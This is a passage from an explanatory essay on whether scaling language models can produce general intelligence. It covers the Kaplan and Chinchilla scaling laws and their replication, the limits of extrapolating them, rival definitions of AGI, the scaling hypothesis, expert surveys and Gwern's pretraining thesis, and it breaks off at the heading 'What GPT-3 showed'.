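# Whether scaling language models can reach general intelligence, and whether they can generate training data for other systems

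## How language models are trained and what scaling laws say

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models, which their makers train further to follow instructions and solve tasks. For years, the most dependable way to improve language models has been to make them larger and train them on more text. Some researchers concluded that continuing to do this would eventually produce general intelligence, meaning roughly human-level ability across most cognitive tasks. Others think some obstacle will prevent this, though they disagree about what it is.

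A separate question is whether language models can produce training data for other systems by labeling examples, writing text, or setting problems. This matters to the dispute about scale because larger models need more text, and the amount people have written is limited.

### Tokens, loss and compute

Language models process and generate text as tokens, which are common words, fragments of rarer words, and punctuation marks. An English token averages about three quarters of a word. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used a collection of web pages containing 16.2 billion words, or 22.9 billion tokens.

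At each position in a text, the network outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary, which in that paper had about 50,000 entries. Those probabilities depend on the network's parameters, which are adjustable numbers that start out random. During training, a program feeds in real text, compares the probabilities with the token that actually came next, and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have made that token more probable. It repeats this over billions or trillions of tokens. Nobody writes in rules of grammar or facts about France, so any that the network ends up containing are there because they helped it predict the next token.

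The loss measures how poorly the model predicts text. For a single token, it is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, one in a hundred gives 4.6, and certainty gives zero. Researchers average this over a large body of text. An average loss of 1.94 means that the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among seven equally likely tokens.

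Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Kaplan and colleagues estimate it at about six operations per parameter per token, two to run the network forward and roughly four to calculate how to adjust each parameter. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens of text therefore takes about 6ND operations. For 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, that is about 5.9 × 10^23. Inference compute is the number of operations used to run the trained model, which is about two per parameter per token because only the forward step is needed.

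### Three stages at which developers can add compute

Pretraining, the broadest stage, trains a model to predict the next token in a very large body of text. A model that has only been pretrained can continue almost any document but makes a poor assistant. It may well follow a question with more questions, since lists of questions are common on the web. Developers usually correct this with a shorter round of training on examples of good answers.

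The next stage is reinforcement learning, which is training by reward. The model attempts a problem, often many times, and a program or another model scores the attempts. Training then makes the model more likely to produce attempts like those that scored well. This lets the model learn without imitating human-written text, for example from mathematics problems with known answers or programming tasks with tests.

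Developers can also use compute after training by having the model write out intermediate steps before it answers. On many problems, longer reasoning gives better answers but uses more inference compute. A 70-billion-parameter model uses about 1.4 × 10^15 operations to write 10,000 tokens of reasoning, so about 400 million such answers would use as much compute as the training run in the example above.

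A model's parameters stay fixed while it answers, but it can still pick up a task from examples or instructions in the prompt. This is called in-context learning. For example, if a prompt gives three English words with their French translations and then a fourth English word alone, a large model will usually supply the fourth translation. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay on OpenAI's GPT-3, Gwern calls this "meta-learning" and emphasizes that nobody had designed the model to do it.

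The best-known scaling laws relate pretraining loss to parameters, tokens and training compute. They don't cover any later gains from reinforcement learning or longer reasoning.

### The laws of 2020 and 2022

Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, trained models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens. When they plotted loss against parameters, data and compute on logarithmic axes, the points fell along straight lines. This indicates a power law, in which multiplying a resource by a given factor reduces the loss by a corresponding factor, whatever the starting amount. The exponents were 0.076 for parameters, 0.095 for data and 0.050 for compute. Doubling the parameters multiplied the loss by 0.95, and using ten times the compute, if allocated well, multiplied it by 0.89. The shape of the network hardly mattered, and varying its ratio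 of width to depth by a factor of 40 changed the loss only slightly.

"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" recommended using most of any additional compute to make models larger. With ten times the compute, a developer should make the model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as much text. The field followed this advice. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, and both were trained on about 300 billion tokens, or between one and two tokens per parameter.

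*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) showed that the advice was wrong. Part of the error came from how Kaplan and colleagues had scheduled their training runs. Training programs make smaller adjustments to a model as a run nears its planned end, and these last adjustments lower the loss. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule for every run, so the loss partway through a run was higher than it would have been if the run had been planned to end there. This made shorter training look worse than it was and skewed the comparison between training longer and using a larger model. Many of their models were also very small, with under 100 million parameters.

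Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models, from 70 million to more than 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, matching the learning-rate schedule to the length of each run. They estimated the best split of a compute budget between model size and training tokens by fixing the model size and varying the tokens, by fixing the compute and varying the model size, and by fitting a formula to all the final losses. All three methods suggested raising parameters and tokens in roughly equal proportion, and the first two gave about 20 tokens per parameter.

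"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" predicted that the best model for Gopher's compute budget would have between 40 and 70 billion parameters. The paper tested this prediction with one expensive run, training a 70-billion-parameter model called Chinchilla on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla beat Gopher, which is four times larger, on almost every task tested. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 academic subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%.

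A ratio of 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a given training budget, but it ignores the cost of running the model afterwards. Developers who expect many users now deliberately exceed this ratio by a wide margin. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of Meta's LLaMA-3 8B, which was trained on roughly 1,900 tokens per parameter to produce a small model that is cheap to run.

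### The formula, worked through

The fitted formula is

L = E + A/N^0.34 + B/D^0.28, with E = 1.69, A = 406.4 and B = 410.7.

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The term with N is the loss added by the network's limited size, which would keep it from matching the ideal predictor even with perfect training. The term with D is the loss added by limited training, since the network has seen only a sample of text and been trained for a limited number of steps. E is the loss that would remain if both terms were zero.

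For Chinchilla's parameter and token counts, the size penalty is 0.083 and the data penalty is 0.163. Together they make up the reducible part of the loss, 0.247 (the terms are rounded), and the predicted loss is 1.94. Using ten times the parameters and ten times the tokens would take a hundred times the compute. The reducible part would fall to 0.124 and the loss to 1.81. A second hundredfold increase in compute, split the same way, would lower the loss to about 1.75.

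| | Parameters | Tokens | Size penalty | Data penalty | Loss, published fit | Loss, corrected fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.99 | 2.00 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| Ten times Chinchilla | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 0.038 | 0.086 | 1.81 | 1.89 |

The row for Gopher illustrates the 2022 argument. Gopher's size penalty is already tiny, and nearly all its avoidable loss comes from training on too little text. The last column uses corrected constants, explained below.

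A hundred times the compute halves the avoidable loss but lowers the total loss by only 6 or 7 percent. The same returns can therefore seem healthy or seem to show that scaling is hitting a limit, depending on which figure is cited. Neither figure can settle arguments about scale until someone shows how much a given drop in loss matters in practice.

### Why E cannot be removed

More parameters and more data shrink the two fractions but do not change E. Hoffmann and colleagues identify E with the entropy of natural text, the uncertainty that would remain for a perfect predictor. For example, if a letter begins "My sister's name is", those words do not determine the name that follows. The best any predictor can do is assign each name a probability equal to its true frequency, and it will still have some loss on whichever name appears.

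Majumdar (2026) generalizes this in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*. The floor is the conditional entropy of the output given the input, which is a property of the task, so no model can get below it, however large. Extra context can lower the floor. For example, an address book in the prompt would help a model predict the sister's name. Majumdar also points out that some tasks have no such floor. An arithmetic problem determines its answer, and so does a full specification for a program, if the program is judged by whether it works. E is therefore not a cap on ability, since a model at the floor on web text could get every sum right even though it couldn't guess strangers' names.

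The figure 1.69 is also less certain than it looks. It is the level at which a fitted curve flattens out, far below the losses of most of the models used in the fit, and it depends on the text and how the text is split into tokens. But leaving this floor out of the formula is worse. Kaplan and colleagues left it out, though they noted that the loss would have to flatten somewhere above zero. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) reports that the omission can easily understate the exponents by more than a factor of two, which probably explains some of the gap between Kaplan's 0.076 and Chinchilla's 0.34.

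### The replication

Two years later, in *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce the formula. They did not have the original data, so they reconstructed about 240 training runs from a published chart, reading each run's size and compute from the position of a dot and its loss from the dot's colour. They found that the published constants fitted these points badly and that the published margins of error were far too narrow. Margins that narrow would have required some 600,000 training runs.

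They traced the problem to two errors. The paper had rounded the data exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data penalty by about 13% at typical dataset sizes. The fitting program had also stopped before it reached the best fit, which the original team confirmed. The corrected constants are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01 with exponent 0.3478, and B = 2085.43 with exponent 0.3658.

The correction changes the estimated best ratio of training text to model size. A compute budget is best split when a little more compute would lower the loss equally whether it went into size or data. This happens when each penalty multiplied by its own exponent gives the same number. For Chinchilla, the published constants give 0.028 for size and 0.046 for data, so by its own team's formula it should have had much more text. Besiroglu and colleagues put the implied ratio at about 70 tokens per parameter. With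 the corrected constants, both products are about 0.028, and the ratio returns to 20, the value that the other two methods had found and that Chinchilla used.

The correction supports the practical advice but changes the forecast. In the worked example, the loss now falls from 1.97 to 1.89, and its reducible part falls from 0.157 to 0.069. The corrected estimate of the irreducible loss is higher, and the loss approaches it faster than the original fit predicted.

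Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found another discrepancy in the 2022 paper, whose parameter counts differ by up to 15.2% from those that a standard formula gives for the same networks. They refitted the law with each version of the counts, and the ratio stayed near 20 tokens per parameter every time. They then deliberately distorted the counts. Multiplying them all by a constant did not change the exponents, but adding a constant to them all moved the size exponent to values between 0.20 and 0.48. The rule of thumb is therefore robust, but the exponents are sensitive to how parameters are counted, such as whether one includes those that store the vocabulary.

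### How far the curve extends

A scaling law is a pattern that researchers fit to a range of training runs, and no theorem guarantees that it continues beyond that range. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatment of deep learning theory, recommends treating it as "a local empirical model", since different experimental conditions produce different slopes. Hoffmann and colleagues acknowledged limits to their own scaling law. They had only two comparable runs at large scale, saw some curvature at the top of the range, and trained every model on less than one full pass through the text.

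An impressive recent test comes from Marin, a community that publishes its models openly. In 2026 it released Delphi, a family of models trained with a single recipe at increasing budgets. Before training the largest, which has 25 billion parameters, on 600 billion tokens, the team put on record a forecast of its final loss, based on smaller models that used 300 times less compute. Marin's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, the description published with one of the models, gives the error as within 0.2%. On the corrected Chinchilla formula, a 300-fold increase in compute lowers the loss by about 16%, so the error was small compared with the expected drop in loss.

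Other tests found somewhat larger errors. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) fits a power law to the Chinchilla models of up to 4 billion parameters and predicts the larger ones with an average error of 1.3%. In *Skaling* (2026), the Chinchilla formula is off by about 0.8% inside the range of one large set of runs and by about 2.5% on runs far outside it. Marin's single recipe may explain part of the difference. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) finds that scaling laws exist even for models of a few million parameters if the training is tuned rigorously, but advises care in extrapolating them.

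An error of one or two percent in loss matters because the curve is so flat that a small error in loss corresponds to a large error in compute. Under the corrected Chinchilla formula, lowering the loss by 1% at the scale of Delphi's largest run takes about 70% more compute. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) took four sets of training runs from the literature, fitted the usual formula by the usual method, and then searched for other constants that matched the data at least as well. They extended the rival curves to 300 times the largest run's compute. Depending on the data set, the curves' estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146. Careless fitting explains only some of that spread. In an artificial example, two fits that were both within 1% of the best possible one still gave estimates that differed about 75-fold.

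The usual error bars are unreliable when scaling laws are used to forecast beyond the range of the fitted data. In a simulation of such forecasts in *Conformalized Scaling Laws*, intervals that should have contained the outcome 95% of the time did so only 61% of the time.

Delphi and *Ambiguous Fits* are compatible. A careful team that keeps its recipe fixed can predict quite accurately what loss its next, much larger run will reach. Predicting the training budget needed to reach a given loss is far less reliable, and long-range predictions about scaling tend to depend on this second kind of forecast.

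### Loss is not ability

Scaling laws describe a model's average error in predicting text like its training text. Kaplan and colleagues found that as their models improved on such text, they also improved on other collections, such as books and Wikipedia, where their error was higher by a roughly constant amount, but this was still a test of text prediction. A clean power law is also not by itself a sign of anything resembling thought. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* reports that networks that predict the next step of random walks produce power laws nearly as good as those for language, and sometimes better.

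Predicting a test score from loss requires another relation, fitted separately. Marin used a two-step regression to forecast Delphi's results on exams and programming problems. Gwern, who is very confident about scaling, notes how much loss remains to be removed and adds, "never mind what real-world capabilities each additional decrement translates into."

Sceptics as well as enthusiasts apply scaling laws for loss to test scores without justifying the step. In *The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns*, Shukla (2025) draws an S-shaped curve of scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, against training compute, and concludes from its flattening that scale alone no longer leads to general intelligence. The curve's exponent, 0.34, comes from the Chinchilla law, where it describes how loss changes with the number of parameters. That law does not include test scores. The curve flattens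 near the top because Shukla chose an S-shape, and scores on any test with a maximum of 100% will flatten somewhere below that maximum.

A model with lower loss does not always do better on a given task. Chinchilla had a lower loss than Gopher and beat it on 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects, but it tied on two and did worse on four (college mathematics, econometrics, moral scenarios and formal logic). Those four could not have been predicted from the scaling formula.

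## What general intelligence means and what the scaling claim says

Checking whether larger models are approaching general intelligence requires first deciding what would count as having it. The usual term is artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Mark Gubrud first used it in a 1997 paper on military technology, for systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed and could replace a human intelligence in nearly any industrial or military operation. Shane Legg, now at Google DeepMind, independently coined the same term in 2001, according to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), and Ben Goertzel used it as the title of a book.

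People have since used the term so loosely that some critics consider it little more than marketing, as Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* reports. That complaint is fair for much of the talk on the subject, but several definitions are specific enough to apply to a real system, and they differ in ways that matter for the argument about scale.

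### Definitions now in use

The definition of intelligence least favorable to scaling comes from François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). Chollet argues that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence because developers can produce it with enough training data or built-in knowledge. A program can become arbitrarily good at chess this way and still be unable to learn anything else. A person who plays chess well had to learn the game using an ability that is useful for many other things. Chess skill is therefore a reasonable sign of intelligence in people, but not in a machine that got its skill some other way.

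Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill. Roughly, a system's score on a task is how far the task departs from what the system was prepared for, divided by the sum of the knowledge it started with and the experience it needed. These scores are averaged over a range of tasks. Two equally skilled systems can then differ greatly in intelligence, because the one that needed less data scores higher. Chollet also built a set of visual puzzles, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), to measure this efficiency. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) objects that such a test may instead measure aptitude for one kind of puzzle. That objection seems right about the puzzles, but it doesn't apply to the definition of intelligence as efficiency.

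In *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) instead grade how well a system performs, separately from how wide a range of tasks it covers. An "Emerging" AGI equals or slightly beats an unskilled person. A "Competent" AGI reaches at least the median of skilled adults on most cognitive tasks, and higher levels require the 90th percentile, the 99th, and finally better performance than any human. Skilled adults are those who have the relevant skill, so English writing, for example, is measured against fluent and literate adults. The researchers rated ChatGPT and its rivals as Emerging as of September 2023, and suggested that Competent AGI comes closest to what most earlier writers had meant by "AGI".

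Under the paper's principles, a system must be able to learn new tasks but does not need physical skill. It qualifies by what it could do, whether or not anyone deploys it. Morris and colleagues did not supply an agreed set of tasks, and they call their own placement of systems approximate.

Burnell and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, have since tried to fill that gap. They divide cognition into ten faculties, including learning, memory, reasoning and social cognition, and propose giving the same unpublished tests to AI systems and to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. Each system would get a profile showing what share of the sample it beats on each faculty. The profiles published so far are of imaginary systems, and they acknowledge that good tests of learning, attention, metacognition (a system's knowledge of its own thinking) and social cognition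 are largely missing.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) offers a more finished battery of tests. It defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". The paper takes ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human mental abilities that psychologists built by studying which test scores correlate. It gives each ability ten points and adapts tests designed for people. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%.

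The 30-point gain between those two totals is hard to attribute to scaling alone, because part of it came from developers adding new kinds of input. Tests involving images or sound account for 12 of the points, and GPT-4 scored zero on these because the version tested could not process either. Another six points came from mathematics, where GPT-5 got full marks, and seven from reasoning about new problems. Three of the ten abilities did not improve. Both models scored zero on long-term memory storage, the ability to retain what they learn from one day to the next, and their scores for memory retrieval and speed did not change.

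Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that the equal weights are also a choice. They recommend publishing the whole profile because a system could score 90% and still have a kind of amnesia. A score of 100% represents mastery of everything tested, which many people with degrees would not manage. The scores date from October 2025 and do not cover models released since.

Companies have tended to prefer economic definitions. OpenAI's charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". An advantage of this definition is that economists already measure work, but Morris and colleagues note that it leaves out abilities with no clear price, and that law or custom might stop a system from doing a job it is capable of. A cruder version, which OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly considered, would count an AI as AGI once it can generate $100 billion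 in profit. Hendrycks and colleagues object that the iPhone has earned billions without being intelligent. Mustafa Suleyman proposes a similar test on a smaller scale, in which an AI has several months to turn $100,000 into $1 million.

Using a permissive definition, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that the best language models were already AGIs because they could discuss almost any topic and attempt a huge range of tasks in several languages. Morris and colleagues agree that generality is essential but reply that a system must also be reliably correct. If Agüera y Arcas and Norvig are right, the question of whether scaling can reach general intelligence was settled by 2023, but few people on either side of the argument seem to think it was.

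### A theorem prover that cannot learn to drive

Suppose a system can prove theorems that no mathematician has proved, but nobody can teach it to drive a car. Whether it has general intelligence depends on the definition, and often on why it cannot drive.

| Definition | What the theorems are worth | What the failure at driving costs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency at acquiring skills | Little, unless the system learned from little data | A great deal, if it reflects slow learning in general | Probably fails |
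| Levels of performance and generality | A very high rating in one narrow field | Nothing, if the problem is physical; the rating itself, if the system cannot learn new tasks | Depends on the cause |
| Battery of ten abilities | At most the points for mathematics and deduction | Only what memory, vision and reaction tests pick up | A partial score |
| Most economically valuable work | Little, since few jobs consist of proving theorems | One kind of work among many | Depends on all its other work |
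| $100 billion in profit | Whatever customers will pay | Nothing | Could pass |

The battery produces perhaps the oddest result. Its mathematics tests run from arithmetic to calculus, so proving a new theorem earns no more credit than solving a calculus problem. This is because the battery takes an educated adult as its standard, and most educated adults don't prove theorems. AI's most striking achievements in mathematics therefore barely affect its score.

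Driving is a useful example because people learn it quickly. In *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, the writer recalls needing 50 supervised hours to qualify for a licence in Florida. At an average of 30 miles an hour, that is 1,500 miles. Waymo's self-driving system has covered more than 200 million miles on real roads, over 100,000 times as far.

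The comparison is less damning than it looks because Waymo's cars kept accumulating miles after they could already drive, and a teenager comes to the first lesson with about sixteen years of watching objects move, plus whatever evolution built in. Chollet's definition accounts for prior knowledge because of such head starts. Still, it would take a lot of prior knowledge to explain a gap this size, and the gap matters under his definition but not under one based only on finished skill.

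The reason for a failure matters just as much for the levels. Morris and colleagues would not count it against a theorem prover that it can't drive, since it has no arms or cameras. But if it also couldn't learn an unfamiliar board game or a new office procedure, it would fail a requirement that they treat as essential. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of claims made for neural networks, would give more weight to physical ability. One of his five proposed tests for AGI is working as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen, though another, translating proofs from ordinary language into symbolic form, would suit the theorem prover well.

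### Where the scaling hypothesis came from

The usual starting point is *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), a short essay by Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Sutton looks back over 70 years of AI research and finds that general methods that use more computation have beaten methods that rely on human insight. In his examples, researchers build in what they know about chess, Go, speech or vision, and this helps at first. Progress then levels off, and eventually a simpler method overtakes theirs by using far more computation. The winning chess program of 1997 relied on massive search, which disappointed researchers who had tried to encode an understanding of the game. The same thing happened in Go about 20 years later, with learning through self-play (the program playing against itself) added to search.

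In the essay, Sutton compares methods with each other and doesn't claim that any of them leads to general intelligence, though people often cite it as support for ever larger language models. He also assumes that computation will keep getting cheaper. He closes by asking for agents "that can discover like we can, not which contain what we have discovered", which is awkward for anyone defending a system trained on the written record of human discoveries. A defender could answer that nobody builds those discoveries in by hand, and that learning from text is still learning. But text may not be the kind of experience Sutton had in mind.

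The explicit hypothesis came a year later, when GPT-3 appeared. In the strong version, as Gwern states it, once researchers have an architecture they can apply fairly uniformly and make larger, they can simply train ever bigger networks, and more sophisticated behavior will emerge because it is the easiest way to do well on all the tasks and data. On this view, human brains look much like scaled-up primate brains, and researchers don't need to find a special ingredient for reasoning or planning.

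Gwern attributed the weak version to DeepMind at the time. On this view, researchers must first find the right algorithms, effectively reconstructing a mammalian brain one module at a time. Scale also matters, because each part of the system will be extremely large and expensive.

Even the strong hypothesis, as first stated, called for "diverse experiences", not just text prediction. Asked whether GPT was part of AGI, Gwern answered, "Not the whole picture, but a big part," and imagined a much larger network, trained on video and robotics data as well as text, at the center of an agent that learns and plans across thousands of tasks. Showing that a pure text predictor lacks something therefore does not by itself refute the original hypothesis.

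### Four claims that go by the same name

Arguments about scaling often go wrong because one side attacks a different claim from the one the other side defends. The boldest claim, the strong hypothesis, is that today's methods will produce general intelligence if they are given only more compute and more varied data.

A more cautious claim is that scaling is enough if present methods also keep improving. Developers would keep finding better training recipes, cleaner data and more efficient architectures, as they have for years, without needing a new basic idea. This claim falls between the two hypotheses, and supporters of either can plausibly claim it as their own.

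Others hold that language models will be one component of a larger system that also needs something they don't provide, such as a lasting memory or a model of the physical world. This is a form of the weak hypothesis. The most negative claim is that the system that eventually reaches general intelligence will owe little to language models.

The boundary between an improved language model and a larger system is blurry, so the choice of definition matters here too. Developers already connect models to search engines and give them prompts long enough to hold an entire project's files. Hendrycks and colleagues call these "capability contortions", in which a strong ability makes up for a missing one. A long prompt can substitute for memory, for instance, but it is expensive and doesn't work for weeks of accumulated experience. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system with its built-in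 tools, partly because outsiders often cannot separate the model from the rest. They admit this is a little like calling a person more intelligent for having a calculator.

So one researcher can look at a language model with a good external memory and conclude that scaling worked, while another concludes that language models needed help, and both could be describing the system accurately.

### The argument in four premises

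The case for scale alone can be set out as an argument:

1. Loss keeps falling as developers add parameters, data and compute.
2. Lower loss brings broader ability.
3. Nothing that general intelligence needs lies outside what this training can teach.
4. There is enough data, compute and money to go as far as necessary.

Someone who accepts all four premises should expect scaling to produce a general intelligence. Without the premise about what training can teach, a model might keep gaining abilities while a necessary one stayed at zero, as memory storage did between GPT-4 and GPT-5. Without the premise about resources, scaling could work in principle but require more resources than are available.

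The scaling laws support the first premise over the ranges that researchers have tested, though the loss cannot fall below a floor. They give much less support to the second premise, and the main reason to believe it is what Gwern calls the pretraining thesis. Once a model has learned spelling, grammar and common phrases, its remaining errors involve harder questions, such as whether a character who died ten sentences ago can speak. To remove those errors, the model has to represent what is happening in the text.

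Gwern calls this thesis "logically impeccable" but says he never found it convincing before GPT-3. The worries he lists correspond closely to the premises. Models might keep learning surface facts without learning anything deeper, so lower loss would not bring the abilities that matter. Abstraction might require an entirely different architecture, in which case this training could not teach everything necessary. Or the method might need more text than exists, or models vastly larger than anyone could build. GPT-3 persuaded him that these obstacles had not materialized. It was good evidence that the approach worked far better than most researchers had expected, but the same obstacles could still appear in later models, so GPT-3's success in 2020 doesn't establish any of the premises all the way up to general intelligence.

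The premises also change with the definition. If general intelligence means outperforming people at most paid work, then a broad collection of skills may be enough, almost regardless of how much data they took to learn. On Chollet's definition, skill gained by adding data should not count as intelligence, so lower loss would help only if it also made the model quicker to learn new things, such as from a few examples in a prompt. The premise about training is much harder to accept if the definition includes cooking and driving than if it covers only desk work.

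Replacing "this training" with "this training and its likely improvements" turns the argument into one for the more cautious claim. People who think language models are one component usually accept that scale brings broader ability but deny that training can teach everything. A critic who thinks language models are off the path entirely has to argue further that what the models learn is of little use to the system that eventually reaches general intelligence. Evidence that language models lack some ability does not establish this.

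### Who holds which claim

Some of the best-known researchers have changed their minds about scaling, or at least their emphasis. In 2020 Gwern wrote that Ilya Sutskever and Dario Amodei, both then at OpenAI, believed in the scaling hypothesis, and that the whole company was betting on it. Amodei went on to lead Anthropic. Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and later left, now calls 2020 to 2025 "the age of scaling" and, in remarks that Transformer quotes, says that it's "back to the age of research again, just with big computers."

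He rejects the claim that scale alone is enough. The research he has in mind still uses big computers, and his position allows for language models to be a component of whatever comes next. His view deserves some weight because he is an early believer who changed his mind, though he also has a company whose appeal depends on there being something left to discover.

Yann LeCun is more negative. Before leaving Meta, where he was chief AI scientist, he said, "We are not going to get to human-level AI just by scaling LLMs" (large language models). Because of the word "just", that sentence rejects only the claim that scaling is enough. His work since then suggests he is close to the stronger claim that language models are off the path to general intelligence. His new company, AMI Labs, is working on world models, which are systems that learn from observation to predict the effects of actions. Its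 architecture predicts abstract summaries instead of individual words or pixels.

Google DeepMind's position is harder to determine. Its researchers deliberately wrote definitions that don't specify how a system should work, and the weak hypothesis that Gwern attributed to the laboratory in 2020 would fit some of its later plans. At the start of 2025 it announced work on "massive generative models that simulate the world". Transformer lists this among the alternatives to scaling language models, but a company with enough money can pursue both, so the announcement doesn't show which approach DeepMind expects to succeed.

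Marcus and Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern deep learning, both helped write *A Definition of AGI*. The paper lists continual learning and hallucination (the confident invention of facts) among the barriers still to overcome. This implies that the systems of 2025 lacked something important, but leaves open whether more scale would supply it. The paper's one concrete suggestion, a module that keeps adjusting the model's weights as it gains experience, sounds more like an addition to language models than a replacement for them.

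### What the surveys asked

The survey that skeptics cite most often comes from a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society. AAAI president Francesca Rossi led 24 experienced researchers who worked on the panel's report between summer 2024 and spring 2025. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that 475 people took part in the survey. *Teun van der Weij's Shortform* notes that about 67% were academics and 19% worked for companies. Asked whether scaling up current AI approaches would achieve AGI, 76% answered "unlikely" or "very unlikely".

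The question covered current approaches of every kind, so it was broader than the headline about language models. Respondents were therefore judging something close to scale alone, and most rejected it. A researcher who expected steady improvement of today's methods to be enough could have answered "unlikely" by reading "scaling" strictly, or "likely" by reading it broadly. The answers don't show which respondents see language models as a component and which see them as a dead end.

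It is also unclear how many people the 76% represents. AAAI (2025) let respondents choose which themes to answer questions on, and only 31%, or about 147 people, chose embodied AI, which concerns systems that act in the physical world. Three quarters of that group agreed that embodiment is important for the future of AI research, but AAAI warns that the group was self-selected. The people who answered the scaling question may have been self-selected too. All the answers also predate GPT-5, so they are best read as expert opinion in early 2025.

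A survey that asks when AGI will arrive doesn't show which of the four claims a respondent believes. A forecaster who thinks scale alone is enough could still give a late date if AGI were defined as, for example, a system that beats nine out of ten professionals in every desk job. Another could give an early date while expecting an entirely new architecture. Combining such forecasts with the AAAI answers into a single expert verdict against scaling would mix a judgment about the method with a guess about when a particular standard will be met.

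## Whether better prediction of text brings general ability

The second premise of the argument for scale is that lower loss brings broader ability. This premise depends largely on Gwern's pretraining thesis, which is about the order in which a model learns patterns in text.

### The pretraining thesis, stage by stage

Gwern measures loss in bits per character. A model's loss is one bit when it gives the correct continuation a probability of one half. One bit equals 0.69 nats, the natural-logarithm unit used in the scaling laws. A model that has learned nothing gives equal probability to all 256 possible values of a byte, so its loss is 8 bits per character. During training, the model learns the easiest regularities first.

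| Loss (bits per character) | What the model has learned | What it writes |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | Nothing | Random bytes |
| About 5 | How common each letter is, and how often a space comes | Gibberish made of letters and digits |
| 3 to 4 | Which words exist, plus punctuation and plurals | Correctly spelled nonsense |
| Under 3 | Which words turn up near each other, such as "Jefferson" and "Washington" | Nonsense that keeps to a topic |
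| About 2 | Some grammar and word order | Sentences that mean something, though often something false |
| 1 to 2 | Consistent pronouns, genre and style | Text that sounds human for a few sentences |
| About 0.7 | Whatever people use when they predict text | Gwern's figure for humans |

Gwern offers these numbers only as illustrations, based on watching small networks that predicted text one letter at a time. The human figure is near the low end of Claude Shannon's 1951 estimate of 0.6 to 1.3 bits, which he made by asking people to guess the next letter of a text.

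The later stages contribute very little to the loss. In the sentence "Janelle ate some ice cream, because she likes sweet things like ice cream," a model with no grasp of gender would choose between "he" and "she" at random, which adds one bit to its loss. Spread over the sentence's 73 or so characters, that is 0.014 bits per character, and most sentences contain no such choice. Forgetting that someone in a story died ten sentences ago adds less than a ten-thousandth of a bit per character, by Gwern's estimate. Yet a human reader notices these errors at once. On this view, most of what people mean by understanding affects only the last small part of the avoidable loss, including understanding cause and effect and what the guests at a dinner party are plotting against each other.

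That explains why reasoning would lower the loss, but a network could also lower it by memorizing more. Gwern argues that memorizing works better early in training, because a network can probably store tens of thousands of worked sums in the space that a general method of addition would take up. But the web contains far more arithmetic than any table of stored sums could hold, so the general method eventually predicts better for its size. He thinks in-context learning arose the same way, because web text contains so many slightly different tasks that a general way of picking up tasks from context works better than learning each one separately.

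However, the pressure to learn such things is weak. In a follow-up essay, *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (2022), Gwern notes that a model will memorize an enormous number of facts before reasoning becomes worth learning, because facts lower the loss a lot and reasoning helps only rarely. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, compares pretraining to a closed-book exam in reciting the internet, and complains that demonstrations of thinking are "entangled" with knowledge in the training data. So a model might learn the valuable abilities very late, after using most of its capacity on trivia.

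Before 2020, Gwern worried that the argument that perfect prediction requires understanding might be correct but have no practical use. Computer scientists already know of procedures that would be intelligent if anyone could run them. One is AIXI, a theoretical agent that no computer of any size could run exactly, and some others would need a computer larger than the universe.

### What GPT-3 showed

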